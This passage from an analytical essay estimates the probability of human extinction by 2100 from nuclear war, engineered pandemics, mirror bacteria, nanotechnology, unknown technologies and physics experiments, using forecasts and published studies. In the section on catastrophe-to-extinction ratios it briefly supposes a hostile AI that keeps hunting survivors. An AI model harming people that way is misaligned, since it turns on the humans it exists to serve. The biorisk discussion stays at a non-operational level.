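Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how six sizes of soot cloud would affect the food available in each country. They estimated that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion, most of them through famine. In almost every country, fish and livestock could not make up for the lost harvests.

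Scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Jon Reisner, got a much milder result by modelling the fires themselves. They simulated an exchange of a hundred 15-kiloton bombs between India and Pakistan. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, and rain soon removed it. When the team instead placed 5 million tonnes of soot high in the atmosphere, as earlier studies had, their climate model cooled by about as much as the models in those studies. The two groups therefore largely agree about the climate effect of high-altitude soot but disagree about how much soot gets there, which depends on how much there is to burn in a city and how fiercely it burns. Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had modelled a thinly built suburb, with too little fuel for a firestorm.

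The dispute matters a great deal for the chance of a global catastrophe but much less for the chance of extinction. Two billion deaths would be about a quarter of humanity, far above the tournament's catastrophe threshold of a tenth, while a regional war with little cooling would probably fall below it. Even 6 billion deaths would leave more than 2 billion people, over 400,000 times the tournament's extinction cut-off of 5,000. Xia's group found that Australia and New Zealand could still produce enough food in the worst case, though refugees might change that. The smoke would also thin out over about a decade, after which survivors could farm more normally.

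For these reasons, Ord knew of no scientifically supported way for an all-out war with current arsenals to cause human extinction, and no solid account of how one would end civilisation permanently. His conclusion did not extend to larger arsenals. The world had more than 70,000 warheads at the peak in the 1980s and about 12,500 in 2023. Ord expected the number to start rising again, perhaps substantially, once the last arms treaty between the United States and Russia lapsed. More warheads would burn more cities, until no cities were left to target.

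Extinction would therefore require a further disaster. A war could leave scattered groups without medicine, fuel or fertiliser, and a pandemic, a second war or a run of bad harvests might then kill them. A probability between 0.01 and 0.1 percent by 2100 is consistent with this, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.074 percent falls within that range. The nuclear specialists' estimate of 0.55 percent seems to require either much worse climate effects than Xia's group found or much more fragile survivors.

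### Whether survivors would recover

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Risk of Extinction From Non-AI Threats Seems Really Low*, puts the risk of extinction from all known threats other than AI at under 0.01 percent over the next hundred years. It argues that a single woman in a bunker with food and frozen sperm could in principle restart the species. A few people should survive unless something hunts down everyone or the Earth becomes unlivable for thousands of years.

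Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on how to rebuild civilisation, concludes that a few hundred men and women could repopulate the world, provided they are all in the same place. Genetic evidence suggests that the Maori descend from about seventy founding women, and so from perhaps 150 people in total. Most Native Americans seem to descend from a group of similar size. Being in the same place matters because 5,000 survivors split into a hundred isolated bands of fifty could be worse off than 300 living together.

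Recovery would also be slow. If the survivors' numbers grew by 2 percent a year, about the fastest the world's population has ever grown, they would need eight centuries to return to the population of the early Industrial Revolution. Dartnell doubts that they could sustain that rate. A few hundred people probably could not farm reliably, so they would return to hunting and gathering, which supports only sparse populations and is very hard to escape.

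The earlier upper limits on natural risk give a rough idea of how dangerous such a long period would be. At the highest annual rate for modern humans, 1 in 87,000, ten thousand years as hunter-gatherers would carry an 11 percent risk of extinction. At the rate for the whole genus, 1 in 870,000, the risk would be about 1 percent. Both rates come from populations larger and more widely spread than a few hundred refugees, so the early generations would face a higher risk. Nearly all of the risk falls after 2100, so it adds almost nothing to the probability of extinction this century. It does count toward existential catastrophe, as does the possibility that people survive but never industrialise again.

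Another commenter objects that the post's reasoning amounts to not being able to think of a way for everyone to die, and that there may be ways nobody has thought of. This objection is harder to answer. The post's author accepts it, and says that unknown risks might be as high as 10 percent, a thousand times the upper limit on the known ones.

### How often a catastrophe becomes an extinction

For each cause, the superforecasters' estimate for a global catastrophe divided by their estimate for extinction gives the number of catastrophes they expected per extinction. The last two columns give each cause's share of the total for all four causes.

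| Cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Catastrophes per extinction | Share of catastrophe | Share of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 54 | 50% | 16% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 6 | 27% | 82% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.002% | 500 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 80 | 10% | 2% |

Nuclear war accounts for half of the expected catastrophes but only a sixth of the extinction risk. The superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4 percent, and their forecasts imply one extinction for every 54 such catastrophes. At that ratio, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe would have to be about 20 percent for nuclear war to match AI as a cause of extinction. Doubling the 4 percent would raise their extinction figure by 0.074 percentage points, about as much as raising their AI extinction figure by a fifth. Refining the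 chance of a nuclear war therefore changes the extinction total very little, and an estimator's time is better spent on the chance that survivors die out and on the causes for which that chance is high.

The ratios make sense given how each cause kills. A famine ends when the sky clears, and a disease runs out of people to infect. But a hostile AI might keep looking for survivors, an exception the forum post allows for.

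Each ratio compares two medians, so it may not match any single forecaster's view, and all of them are opinions not backed by any record. Other groups give different ratios. For nuclear war, the 2008 survey's medians give 10 to 1, where a catastrophe means a billion deaths. The Metaculus figures and Rodriguez's guesses in the nuclear example above imply about 39 to 1. For AI, the AI specialists in the tournament gave 4 to 1. All of these groups think a nuclear catastrophe is much less likely to end in extinction than AI specialists think an AI catastrophe is. The gap is widest for the superforecasters, so AI's 82 percent share partly reflects their optimism that people would survive war and disease.

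The older Metaculus forecasts, which also cover climate change, gave a 1.6 percent chance that warming or an attempt to engineer the climate would kill more than 10 percent of humanity, and a 0.016 percent chance that it would kill more than 95 percent. The second outcome is 100 times less likely than the first, and the chance of extinction could be lower still, since some of the remaining 5 percent might survive.

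### Counting climate change once

A drought could lead to a nuclear war that causes human extinction. Including that scenario in both the climate and nuclear estimates would count it twice in the total. Forecasters who put the probability of extinction from nuclear war at 0.074 percent presumably took future warming into account, so their estimate already includes wars driven by climate change.

The simplest safeguard against double counting is to classify each path to extinction by its direct cause of death, so a nuclear war set off by a meteor counts as nuclear war. The climate row then covers only extinction from heat, hunger, storms and cloud breakup, and its probability is very small. A note beside each of the other rows gives climate change's indirect contribution, which is how much that row's probability would fall if warming stopped today. The note requires only the causal chain from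 warming to that risk. The rules for dividing blame between causes come later, with the AI share.

Suppose warming makes a catastrophic nuclear war 10 percent more likely and also makes survivors 10 percent more likely to die out, which is the latent risk that Kemp and colleagues describe. Nuclear extinction risk is then 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21 times what it would be without warming. The superforecasters' 0.074 percent would be 0.061 percent without warming, so climate change is responsible for the other 0.013 percentage points. The nuclear row stays at 0.074 percent, and the total doesn't change.

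If climate change caused half the extinction risk from nuclear war and disease, this indirect effect would account for about 0.04 percentage points of the superforecasters' total, a ninth of the risk they assigned to AI. Using the specialists' much higher estimates of 0.55 percent for nuclear war and 1.01 percent for disease, it would account for nearly 0.8 points, about a quarter of the 3 percent that AI specialists assigned to AI. Even under this extreme assumption, climate change is an important source of extinction risk only for someone who already thinks extinction from nuclear war and engineered disease is relatively likely.

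## Assessing biotechnology

Ord's estimate of the risk from an engineered pandemic, 1 in 30, is over 300 times the superforecasters' 1 in 10,000. Most of that gap probably comes from disagreement about what biotechnology will be able to do later this century and how many people would want to use it to kill everyone.

### What a disease would have to do

To cause extinction, a disease would have to reach nearly every community on Earth and kill nearly everybody it infected before doctors and governments could stop it. A pathogen that infected every person alive and killed 99 percent of them would leave about 80 million survivors, 16,000 times the tournament's extinction cut-off of 5,000.

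Natural diseases fall far short of this, partly because a pathogen needs living hosts to spread, so strains that kill quickly often spread less. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, point out that some diseases kill almost everyone who goes untreated, and others have reached almost every human community, but no known disease does both. The main reason for ranking engineered pathogens as a greater risk than natural ones is that someone could try to combine traits that evolution tends to keep apart.

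Estimates of how dangerous engineered pathogens are compared with natural ones vary widely. Ord rated them about 330 times as dangerous, the tournament's biorisk experts 100 times, respondents to the 2008 survey 40 times and the superforecasters five times.

Disease has nearly destroyed whole peoples. When European diseases reached the north-east of North America, the Massachusett lost an estimated 86 percent of their population and the Western Abenaki 98 percent. They had no immunity, and several new diseases struck at once. Even so, a 98 percent loss worldwide today would leave more than 160 million people.

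### Three models

No disease has come close to causing human extinction, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie made three separate estimates of the risk. One reuses the 2008 Oxford survey's medians for engineered and natural pandemics.

Another model starts from laboratory accidents. A 2015 assessment by the firm Gryphon Scientific put the yearly chance that American research on potentially pandemic pathogens would accidentally start a global pandemic at 0.002 to 0.1 percent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this because the assessment rated deliberate misuse about as serious as accidents. They then multiplied it by four, assuming that a quarter of such research happens in the United States, which gave a 0.016 to 0.8 percent chance of a pandemic each year. They also assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction or permanent collapse.

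The remaining model extrapolates from past attacks and wars with a power law, in which every tenfold increase in an event's size makes it rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with chemical or biological weapons the factor is about 3, so the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is roughly *x*^(−0.5), or 0.0014 percent for 5 billion deaths. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of the attacks that large would lead to extinction. For wars the exponent is −0.41, so about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed that a new war starts every two years, that biological weapons cause the deaths in a tenth of the wars that large, and that a tenth of those lead to extinction.

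| Model | Calculation | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | Median answers for natural and engineered pandemics | 0.05% to 2% |
| Laboratory research | 0.016–0.8% a year × 1/10,000 | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Power law, terrorism | 1 attack a year × 0.0014% × 1/10 | 0.014% |
| Power law, war | 1 war every 2 years × 0.01% × 1/10 × 1/10 | 0.005% |

The survey's estimate for engineered pandemics is about 140 times the terrorism estimate and 250 times the top of the laboratory range. Its respondents were guessing about the next nine decades of biotechnology, while the other models assume that past rates will continue. Millett and Snyder-Beattie acknowledge that their historical models are conservative because the models leave out the main source of future risk, technology that makes advanced weapons much easier to build.

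The laboratory model depends heavily on its assumption that 1 in 10,000 pandemics would end in extinction, a figure its developers describe as somewhat arbitrary. At the model's highest pandemic rate, 1 pandemic in 40 would have to end in extinction to match the survey's 2 percent. At its lowest rate, the model could not reach 2 percent even if every pandemic ended in extinction, because the chance of any such pandemic in a century is only 1.6 percent.

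The power law has to hold from attacks that kill a handful of people up to attacks that kill most of humanity. Taken literally, it also gives a chance of more than 100 billion deaths, so it must break down somewhere. Small errors in the exponent matter a great deal, since changing it from −0.5 to −0.6 cuts the chance of 5 billion deaths by a factor of nine. *Cozy Catastrophes* (2012), a statistician's blog post, recalls testing 24 quantities said to follow power laws and flatly rejecting the claim for seven, which is a reason for caution about power laws in general.

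The terrorism estimate also seems to mix two ways of counting attacks. The formula describes attacks with at least one victim, but the rate of one attack a year comes from a list of 42 incidents between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anyone. With one deadly attack in about 40 years, the estimate falls from 0.014 percent a century to about 0.0003 percent.

Even so, the low results aren't safe to use without adjustment. Someone who thinks the survey's 2 percent estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right would still get a risk of at least 0.02 percent, which is more than any of the historical calculations gives.

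### The dispute over Ord's 1 in 30

The case for a high estimate starts with biotechnology becoming cheaper and requiring less skill. As more people become able to make a dangerous pathogen, it becomes more likely that one of them wants to kill everyone. If one capable person in ten million would try, the chance of at least one attempt is 0.01 percent with a thousand capable people and about 10 percent with a million.

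According to Millett and Snyder-Beattie, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sought biological weapons specifically to cause human extinction, and a group called R.I.S.E. wanted to destroy most of humanity to protect nature. Aum killed people with nerve gas, but its biological weapons never worked.

States have had far more money and skill than non-state groups. The histories that Millett and Snyder-Beattie use describe seven state biological weapons programmes before 1945 and nine between 1945 and 1994, with 18 known or suspected uses in 85 years. The Soviet programme ran until 1992, two decades after the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning these weapons. There is no evidence that any state tried to build a weapon that could threaten humanity, but a war between great powers or the collapse of the treaty could change states' incentives.

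Sceptics doubt that states have the incentives to build biological weapons. A nuclear power can prove that its weapons work by testing them, whereas a government with a secret pathogen could hardly prove it had one without helping other countries prepare a defence. Williams reports that many forecasters in the tournament saw little strategic value in a weapon that nobody can aim, when bullets, poisons and nuclear weapons are available. Others thought that a state without nuclear weapons might still want one. In an October 2025 article on the prospects of a biological arms race, Glenn Cross and Seth Carus conclude that advances in biotechnology do not automatically produce new state weapons programmes, according to a summary by CGSR (2026), a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

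For individuals and small groups, the high case is weakest in assuming that skill and the wish to kill everyone are unrelated. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* attributes the rarity of attacks partly to how seldom one person has both. The record so far supports this. The 2015 assessment listed 66 biological crimes and terrorist incidents over about four decades, which killed six people in total.

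Isolated people, such as uncontacted tribes, are another obstacle to extinction by disease. *People in bunkers, "sardines" and why biorisks may be overrated* doubts that a disease could cause extinction but accepts that one could cause a global catastrophe. Medicine should also help, since far more researchers work on preventing disease than on causing it. A single country that kept a pathogen out would be enough to prevent extinction. The usual reply is that an attacker would design a pathogen to get past these defences. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that bringing every country's health system up to international standards would cut deaths from ordinary biological attacks by 20 percent but extinction risk by only 1 percent.

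The experts' other forecasts in the tournament offer a check on their higher figure. They expected about 3.4 biological attacks that kill more than 1,000 people by 2050, and the superforecasters expected 2. For attacks that kill more than 100,000, the experts' median was zero, below the superforecasters' 0.19. Yet the experts thought extinction by an engineered pathogen 100 times more likely. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their totals with the separate paths to extinction, or that the experts had other paths in mind, such as an AI releasing a pathogen by itself. The extinction question also runs to 2100, so a forecaster could consistently put nearly all the danger after 2050. Still, the experts' 1 percent comes from only seven people and seems to be an overall impression.

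Few better surveys of specialists exist. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* finds only three and treats only one as reliable. That 2026 study invited 25 experienced biosecurity experts and got answers from 13, who were slightly more worried about natural pathogens than engineered ones.

Another criticism concerns the value of reducing the risk. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated that spending $250 billion on health systems over a century would save a year of life for between 12 cents and $1,600. They assumed that humanity would otherwise last another 1.6 million years, with 10 billion people alive at a time. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that such estimates overstate the value of preventing extinction, partly because they ignore background risk, the risk from all other causes. If humanity faced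 Ord's 1 in 6 chance of catastrophe every century, it would last about 600 more years on average, and the benefit would shrink by a factor of about 2,700.

Defenders can reply that the danger may fall once people learn to manage it, and that a small chance of a very long future dominates the average. A 1 in 400 chance of lasting 640 million years alone gives 1.6 million expected years. Either way, the argument affects how much to spend on prevention but does not change the probability of extinction.

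### Mirror bacteria

The published lists of risks don't mention mirror bacteria because all of the lists came out before the December 2024 warning about them. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth consistently uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has built, would be a synthetic cell made from the opposite forms.

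Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists called for a halt to research aimed at creating mirror bacteria. They argued that the bacteria would probably resist the organisms that eat ordinary bacteria and get past the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The bacteria could then spread through the environment and cause lethal infections in many species.

Ordinary pandemics are less of an extinction threat because isolation protects people from a disease that passes from person to person, and because the disease runs out of hosts. Neither isolation nor a shortage of hosts would help much against an organism that lived in the environment and also killed the crops and animals that survivors needed.

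The forum post *moderately skeptical of risks of mirror biology*, published a week after the warning, is by a non-biologist who had earlier doubted that mirror life could cause a global catastrophe. The report persuaded the writer that mirror bacteria could do so if someone developed them, though some doubts remained. The post treats mirror bacteria, not mirror viruses, as the concern. In the 2026 discussion under *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, one participant put existential risk from biology at about 1 in 10 million, arguing that the Earth's surface would have to become unlivable for a long time. The same person admitted to not having looked into mirror bacteria, which another participant offered as an example of a threat that could have that effect.

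The major lists include no forecast of the risk from mirror bacteria, so any number is a guess. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that somebody builds them before 2100, a 1 in 10 chance that they then escape or somebody releases them, and a 1 in 10 chance that this kills everyone by that date, the risk is 0.1 percent, ten times the superforecasters' figure for all engineered pathogens. Each factor could easily be ten times too high, particularly if scientists keep to the halt. Ord's row for unforeseen risks already covers this risk, so adding it to his table without reducing that row would count it twice.

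### What AI adds

Opinion on AI's contribution to biological risk changed quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, a review published in December 2024, found that the language models and biological AI tools of the time posed no immediate risk. Within six months, according to *how to solve ai biosecurity*, OpenAI had concluded that its models were approaching the point where they could make bioterrorist attacks substantially more likely. Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 improved people's performance on relevant tasks 2.53 times, and activated stricter safeguards.

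*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the most detailed forecast. In it, 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. The experts' reasoning therefore implies a present estimate closer to 1.5 percent than to 0.3 percent. Only about 3 percent of the 1,500 specialists invited finished the survey, which organisers had warned could take up to 15 hours.

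The experts also thought precautions could remove most of the increase. They put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI companies kept their leading models' weights private and blocked attempts to trick the models into unsafe answers, and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

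Other estimates are similar. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* models only lone attackers and finds that AI help might raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15 to 1.0 percent. In late 2025, forecasters on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* gave a 7 percent chance that bioengineering would cause a major epidemic before 2030, or about 1.7 percent a year. That question also counts epidemics among animals and plants, so the figure for human epidemics alone should be lower.

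The evidence from 2026 concerns capability and intent more than probability. The Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* reports an American biodefence commission's view that AI now shortens work that once took years of specialised training and expensive laboratories. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, notes that Anthropic disclosed five cases of users who hid their countries while asking its model for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. However, forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, most often expected a major AI accident or attack to involve infrastructure failures or hacking rather than biology, and deliberate weaponisation by people ranked lower. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard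 on which AI models also forecast human-caused epidemics, but it treats $220 billion of damage as equivalent to 100,000 deaths, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 study's.

The table gives the share of human-caused epidemics that would have to end in extinction for each estimate to be correct, or in existential catastrophe for Ord's. The shares are calculated from these forecasts, none of which is about extinction, and assume that the yearly rate stays constant.

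| Yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic | Expected number by 2100 | Superforecasters (0.01%) | Biorisk experts (1%) | Ord (1 in 30, over a century) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.22 | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 22 | 1 in 9 |
| 1.5% | 1.1 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 45 |

An epidemic counts here once it has killed 100,000 people, a small fraction of COVID-19's toll, so most would come nowhere near causing extinction. At the higher rate of epidemics, Millett and Snyder-Beattie's 1 in 10,000 gives a risk of 0.011 percent by 2100, almost exactly the superforecasters' figure. If AI also helps people design deadlier pathogens, rather than only make known ones, the fraction of epidemics that cause extinction would rise along with their number. A tenfold rise in that fraction would bring the risk to about 0.1 percent. A range of 0.01 to 0.1 percent therefore seems reasonable for engineered pathogens,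 with mirror bacteria listed separately. Anyone defending an estimate of 1 percent or more would have to explain why at least one in about a hundred human-caused epidemics would kill everyone.

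## Assessing nanotechnology and technologies not yet known

A mirror bacterium would be dangerous because it could multiply in the open and hardly anything would eat it. People had the same fear about machines long before anyone warned about mirror life. Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing, is a proposed way of building things molecule by molecule, with machinery about the size of a cell. Such machinery could in principle copy itself. A machine weighing as much as a bacterium, about a trillionth of a gram, would need 100 doublings to reach a trillion tonnes, roughly the dry weight of all life on Earth. At one doubling an hour, that would take about four days, though real machines would run short of energy and raw materials first.

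Chemists can make molecules that turn like motors and can fold DNA into boxes and hinges, and physicists can push single atoms around a surface. But nobody has built a machine that can survive outdoors and copy itself from whatever it finds there, as living things do.

### The accident and the weapon

"Grey goo" is an accident in which self-copying machines escape and eat the living world. It is better known than the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, but probably less likely. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom lists ways for engineers to prevent it. They could avoid self-copying altogether, make the machines depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, keep them in sealed containers, or design them so that almost any copying error stops them working. But he warns that military uses could still create a risk of accidents, as they have with nuclear technology. Engineers could have used it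 only for power stations, but governments wanted weapons, and weapons on high alert can go off by accident.

Someone who wanted to destroy the world would leave out all those precautions. Bostrom thought a destructive machine would be much easier to build than a defence against it, and hard to regulate because it needs no rare isotopes or large factories. States might also race to build such weapons, and each might see an advantage in striking first. He ranked deliberate misuse of nanotechnology as the most likely sudden cause of extinction, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed AI, and ranked a nanotechnology accident sixth. Respondents to the 2008 survey also considered nanotechnology weapons a greater danger than accidents.

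### Why the estimate fell

Later estimates are hundreds of times lower:

| Date | Who | Catastrophe | Extinction or near-extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Oxford survey, weapons only | 10% (a billion dead) | 5% |
| 2015 | Pamlin and Armstrong | – | 0.01% |
| Early 2021 | Metaculus | 0.57% | – |
| June 2022 | Metaculus | 0.17% | 0.06% |
| September 2023 | Metaculus | 0.02% | 0.01% |

Estimates of the chance of a nanotechnology catastrophe have fallen, but estimates of how deadly one would be have barely changed. In 2008, people thought half of such catastrophes would end in extinction. The corresponding Metaculus ratio was about a third in 2022, a half in 2023 and 48 percent in late 2025, according to the page for Metaculus' *If a global catastrophe occurs, will it be due to nanotechnology failure-mode?* (2018).

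Much of the fall in the nanotechnology estimate comes from asking different people. Between the 2008 survey and the September 2023 forecasts, the estimate for nuclear war fell by a factor of 17 and the estimate for engineered pandemics by a factor of 29, though neither danger had clearly shrunk. The estimate for nanotechnology fell by a factor of 500. If the change of respondents accounts for a factor of 17 to 29, a further factor of about 17 to 30 is left to explain.

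Lack of progress alone can explain a fall in the estimates by a factor of two or three at most. Suppose somebody in 2008 gave the machines an even chance of arriving by 2100, with every year equally likely. After 15 years without them, that chance should have fallen only to 46 percent. If the person had instead given them an even chance of arriving within 20 years and otherwise expected them never to arrive, it should have fallen only to 20 percent. The slow progress could explain a larger fall if it also convinced people that the idea was unworkable, but none of the published lists cites a result showing that it is.

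Fashion probably explains much of the rest. Forecasters turned their attention to AI and may have reclassified some of the risk from nanotechnology as AI risk. Bostrom had already imagined a superhuman mind perfecting nanotechnology for its own purposes, and a forecaster who expects that would probably count it under AI. The sixfold drop between 2022 and 2023 is especially hard to attribute to any discovery about nanotechnology.

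The 0.01 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks. Tamay, in *A Global Catastrophe This Century*, explains that the site calculates its extinction figures by multiplying three forecasts: the chance of any global catastrophe, the chance that a given cause is responsible, and the chance that the catastrophe then kills at least 95 percent of people. The unweighted forecast for the second was 2 percent in late 2025. Multiplying that by the 48 percent and by the roughly 12 percent chance of a catastrophe implied by the 2023 list gives 0.12 percent, twelve times the published figure. The weighted forecast may well be better, since people who enter 2 percent on such a question may not have thought hard about whether they mean 0.2 percent. But it depends on a few people accurately estimating a very small probability.

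### What the totals leave over

Some of the danger may come from technologies that nobody has thought of. One way to estimate it is to take a group's total and remove the causes it named. In the 2008 survey the named causes were AI (5 percent), nanotechnology weapons (5), all wars (4), the biggest engineered pandemic (2), the biggest nanotechnology accident (0.5), the biggest natural pandemic (0.05) and nuclear terrorism (0.03). Nuclear war is part of all wars. If the causes are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

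0.95 × 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.98 × 0.995 × 0.9995 × 0.9997 = 0.844,

which means a 15.6 percent chance of extinction. The respondents' total was 19 percent, so their chance of survival was 0.81. Everything else must then leave a survival chance of 0.81/0.844, or 0.96, and so carries a risk of about 4 percent. The simple subtraction made earlier left only 2.4, because adding the causes counts twice the cases in which two of them would each have killed everyone.

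The 4 percent is a poor estimate of unknown risks. It includes climate change, asteroids and everything else the questionnaire left out, and it is sensitive to the total. A median total of 15 percent would have left nothing over, and 25 percent would have left 11. The medians for individual risks also need not add up to the median total, and the error can go either way. The tournament's medians could leave a remainder even when there was no other risk to account for. The remainder can also be too small. Suppose one person gives AI 4 percent and nanotechnology nothing, another does the reverse, and a third gives each of them 4. The median for each risk is 4 percent. If the three people's totals are 4, 4 and 8, the median total is also 4, and the remainder is minus 4.

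Asking directly about "other risks", as Metaculus does, avoids this problem. The near-extinction forecast for that question was 0.11 percent in June 2022 and 0.13 percent in September 2023, far below the forecast for AI but about twice the one for nuclear war.

### Direct judgements and the historical record

Ord estimates the risk from unforeseen human-made causes at 1 in 30 over a century, about 25 times the Metaculus forecast. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* notes that Pamlin and Armstrong put unknown risks at 0.1 percent, which was ten times their figure for anything else on their list except AI. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives 3 percent but calls its own estimate poorly thought out.

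Ord supports his figure with a thought experiment. If scientists in 1930 had listed the dangers of the next hundred years, they would have missed most of the ones in his book. The same exercise for 1975 gives a very different answer:

| Risk | Ord's estimate | On a list made in 1930? | On a list made in 1975? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | No, there were no computers | Yes, scientists had discussed it since the 1950s |
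| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | No | Yes, genetic engineering dates from the 1960s |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | No, fission came in 1938 | Yes, but without nuclear winter |
| Climate change | 0.1% | Unlikely | Possibly |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Part of "other" | No | Unlikely |
| Mirror bacteria | None | No | No |

The 1930 scientists would have missed AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war, which together make up 98 percent of the risk Ord assigns to specific causes. The 1975 scientists could have named all three, but would have missed mainly nanotechnology and mirror bacteria. If the risk is 0.01 to 0.06 percent from nanotechnology and, as a rough guess, 0.1 percent from mirror bacteria, a correct allowance for unknown risks in 1975 would have been between 0.1 and 0.2 percent, close to both Pamlin and Armstrong's figure and the Metaculus forecast.

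The record supports either a large or a small estimate, depending on the starting year, and AI accounts for nearly all of the difference. Ord's 1 in 30 amounts to about a 1 in 4 chance of another surprise as large as the 13.4 percent that the 1930 list would have missed. That seems high but not absurd. The comparison is also a little unfair to the 1930 scientists, because their hundred years end in 2030 and none of the dangers they missed has come close to killing everyone so far.

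*The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* draws a more worrying lesson, that the next risks to be discovered may be worse than those already known. Natural risks are old and small, nuclear war is newer and larger, and the risks from technology still in development look larger still. The essay puts confidence in this argument at no more than 50 percent and sets out several replies. One is that poorly understood dangers always look big at first. Asteroids seemed a plausible way for humanity to end until people worked out how rarely large ones strike. Nanotechnology fits this reply well, since it went from the top of the list of risks to the bottom, though without the kind of evidence that settled the matter for asteroids.

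Another reply is that Ord's categories are broad enough to cover most of what could happen. The author tried to test this with a complete classification, but gave up after about a dozen entries, such as a worldwide loss of the wish to have children. According to the essay, Ord didn't go above 1 in 30 because he thinks people will probably take these dangers more seriously by the time new ones appear. That is a reason to expect less risk from future inventions, but not from dangers that already exist unnoticed, as nuclear winter did from the first large arsenals until the early 1980s.

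### The urn of inventions

Bostrom and van der Merwe, in *How vulnerable is the world?*, compare invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. One example would be a nuclear bomb that anyone could make at home from ordinary materials. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that before the research was done.

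Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, as quoted in *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly a world with limited policing, weak global government and many people with different motives.

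The hypothesis is hard to turn into a probability of extinction by 2100 because it gives no date, concerns devastation, which is much less than extinction, and doesn't specify how many black balls the urn holds. The formula for events that have never happened, 1/(3*n*), could be used to estimate the chance that the next ball is black, but the answer depends on what counts as a ball. The chance is about 7 percent if only about five inventions since 1945 have been powerful enough to count, and 0.07 percent if 500 have.

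The urn picture also treats each draw as separate, but one invention often protects people against another, as vaccines do against disease. Stopping all new invention would therefore carry its own risk. Bostrom can answer that protection may come too late, as he worried it might with nanotechnology. The urn is most useful as a reason not to treat past luck as proof of safety.

### Bounding the risk from physics experiments

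Physicists have had to put limits on dangers that nobody has ever seen. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York State, people worried that smashing gold nuclei together might destroy the Earth. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues examined three ways this could happen. The collisions might make a black hole that swallowed the planet, tip empty space into a lower-energy state that spread at the speed of light, or make a strangelet, a lump of hypothetical "strange matter" that turned ordinary matter into more of itself. For the last disaster to happen, strangelets would have to be stable, negatively charged and easy enough to produce, and theory suggests that none of this is likely.

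Their main evidence apart from theory was that nature has already done the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and they collide with each other and with planets and stars all the time. About 10^47 collisions like RHIC's have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us, and RHIC was due to make 2 × 10^11. If none of the natural ones upset empty space, the chance that RHIC would do so is at most about

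(2 × 10^11) / 10^47 = 2 × 10^−36.

This bound has a gap because nobody would be here to notice if empty space had collapsed, so our existence is only weak evidence that it can't. Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap by using how late Earth formed to set a separate limit of one such disaster per billion years. Natural events should trigger these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do, so the yearly risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. They published this result five years after RHIC began running.

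The strangelet bounds were weaker. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, objected to how physicists had described them. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz put the chance that RHIC would destroy the Earth over its ten-year life at less than 2 in 100 million, and called this a safe limit. With 6 billion people then alive, that limit allows up to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz also said that it was safe to run the collider for 500 million years, but if the risk were as high as their bound, the chance of destroying the Earth over that time would be about 63 percent.

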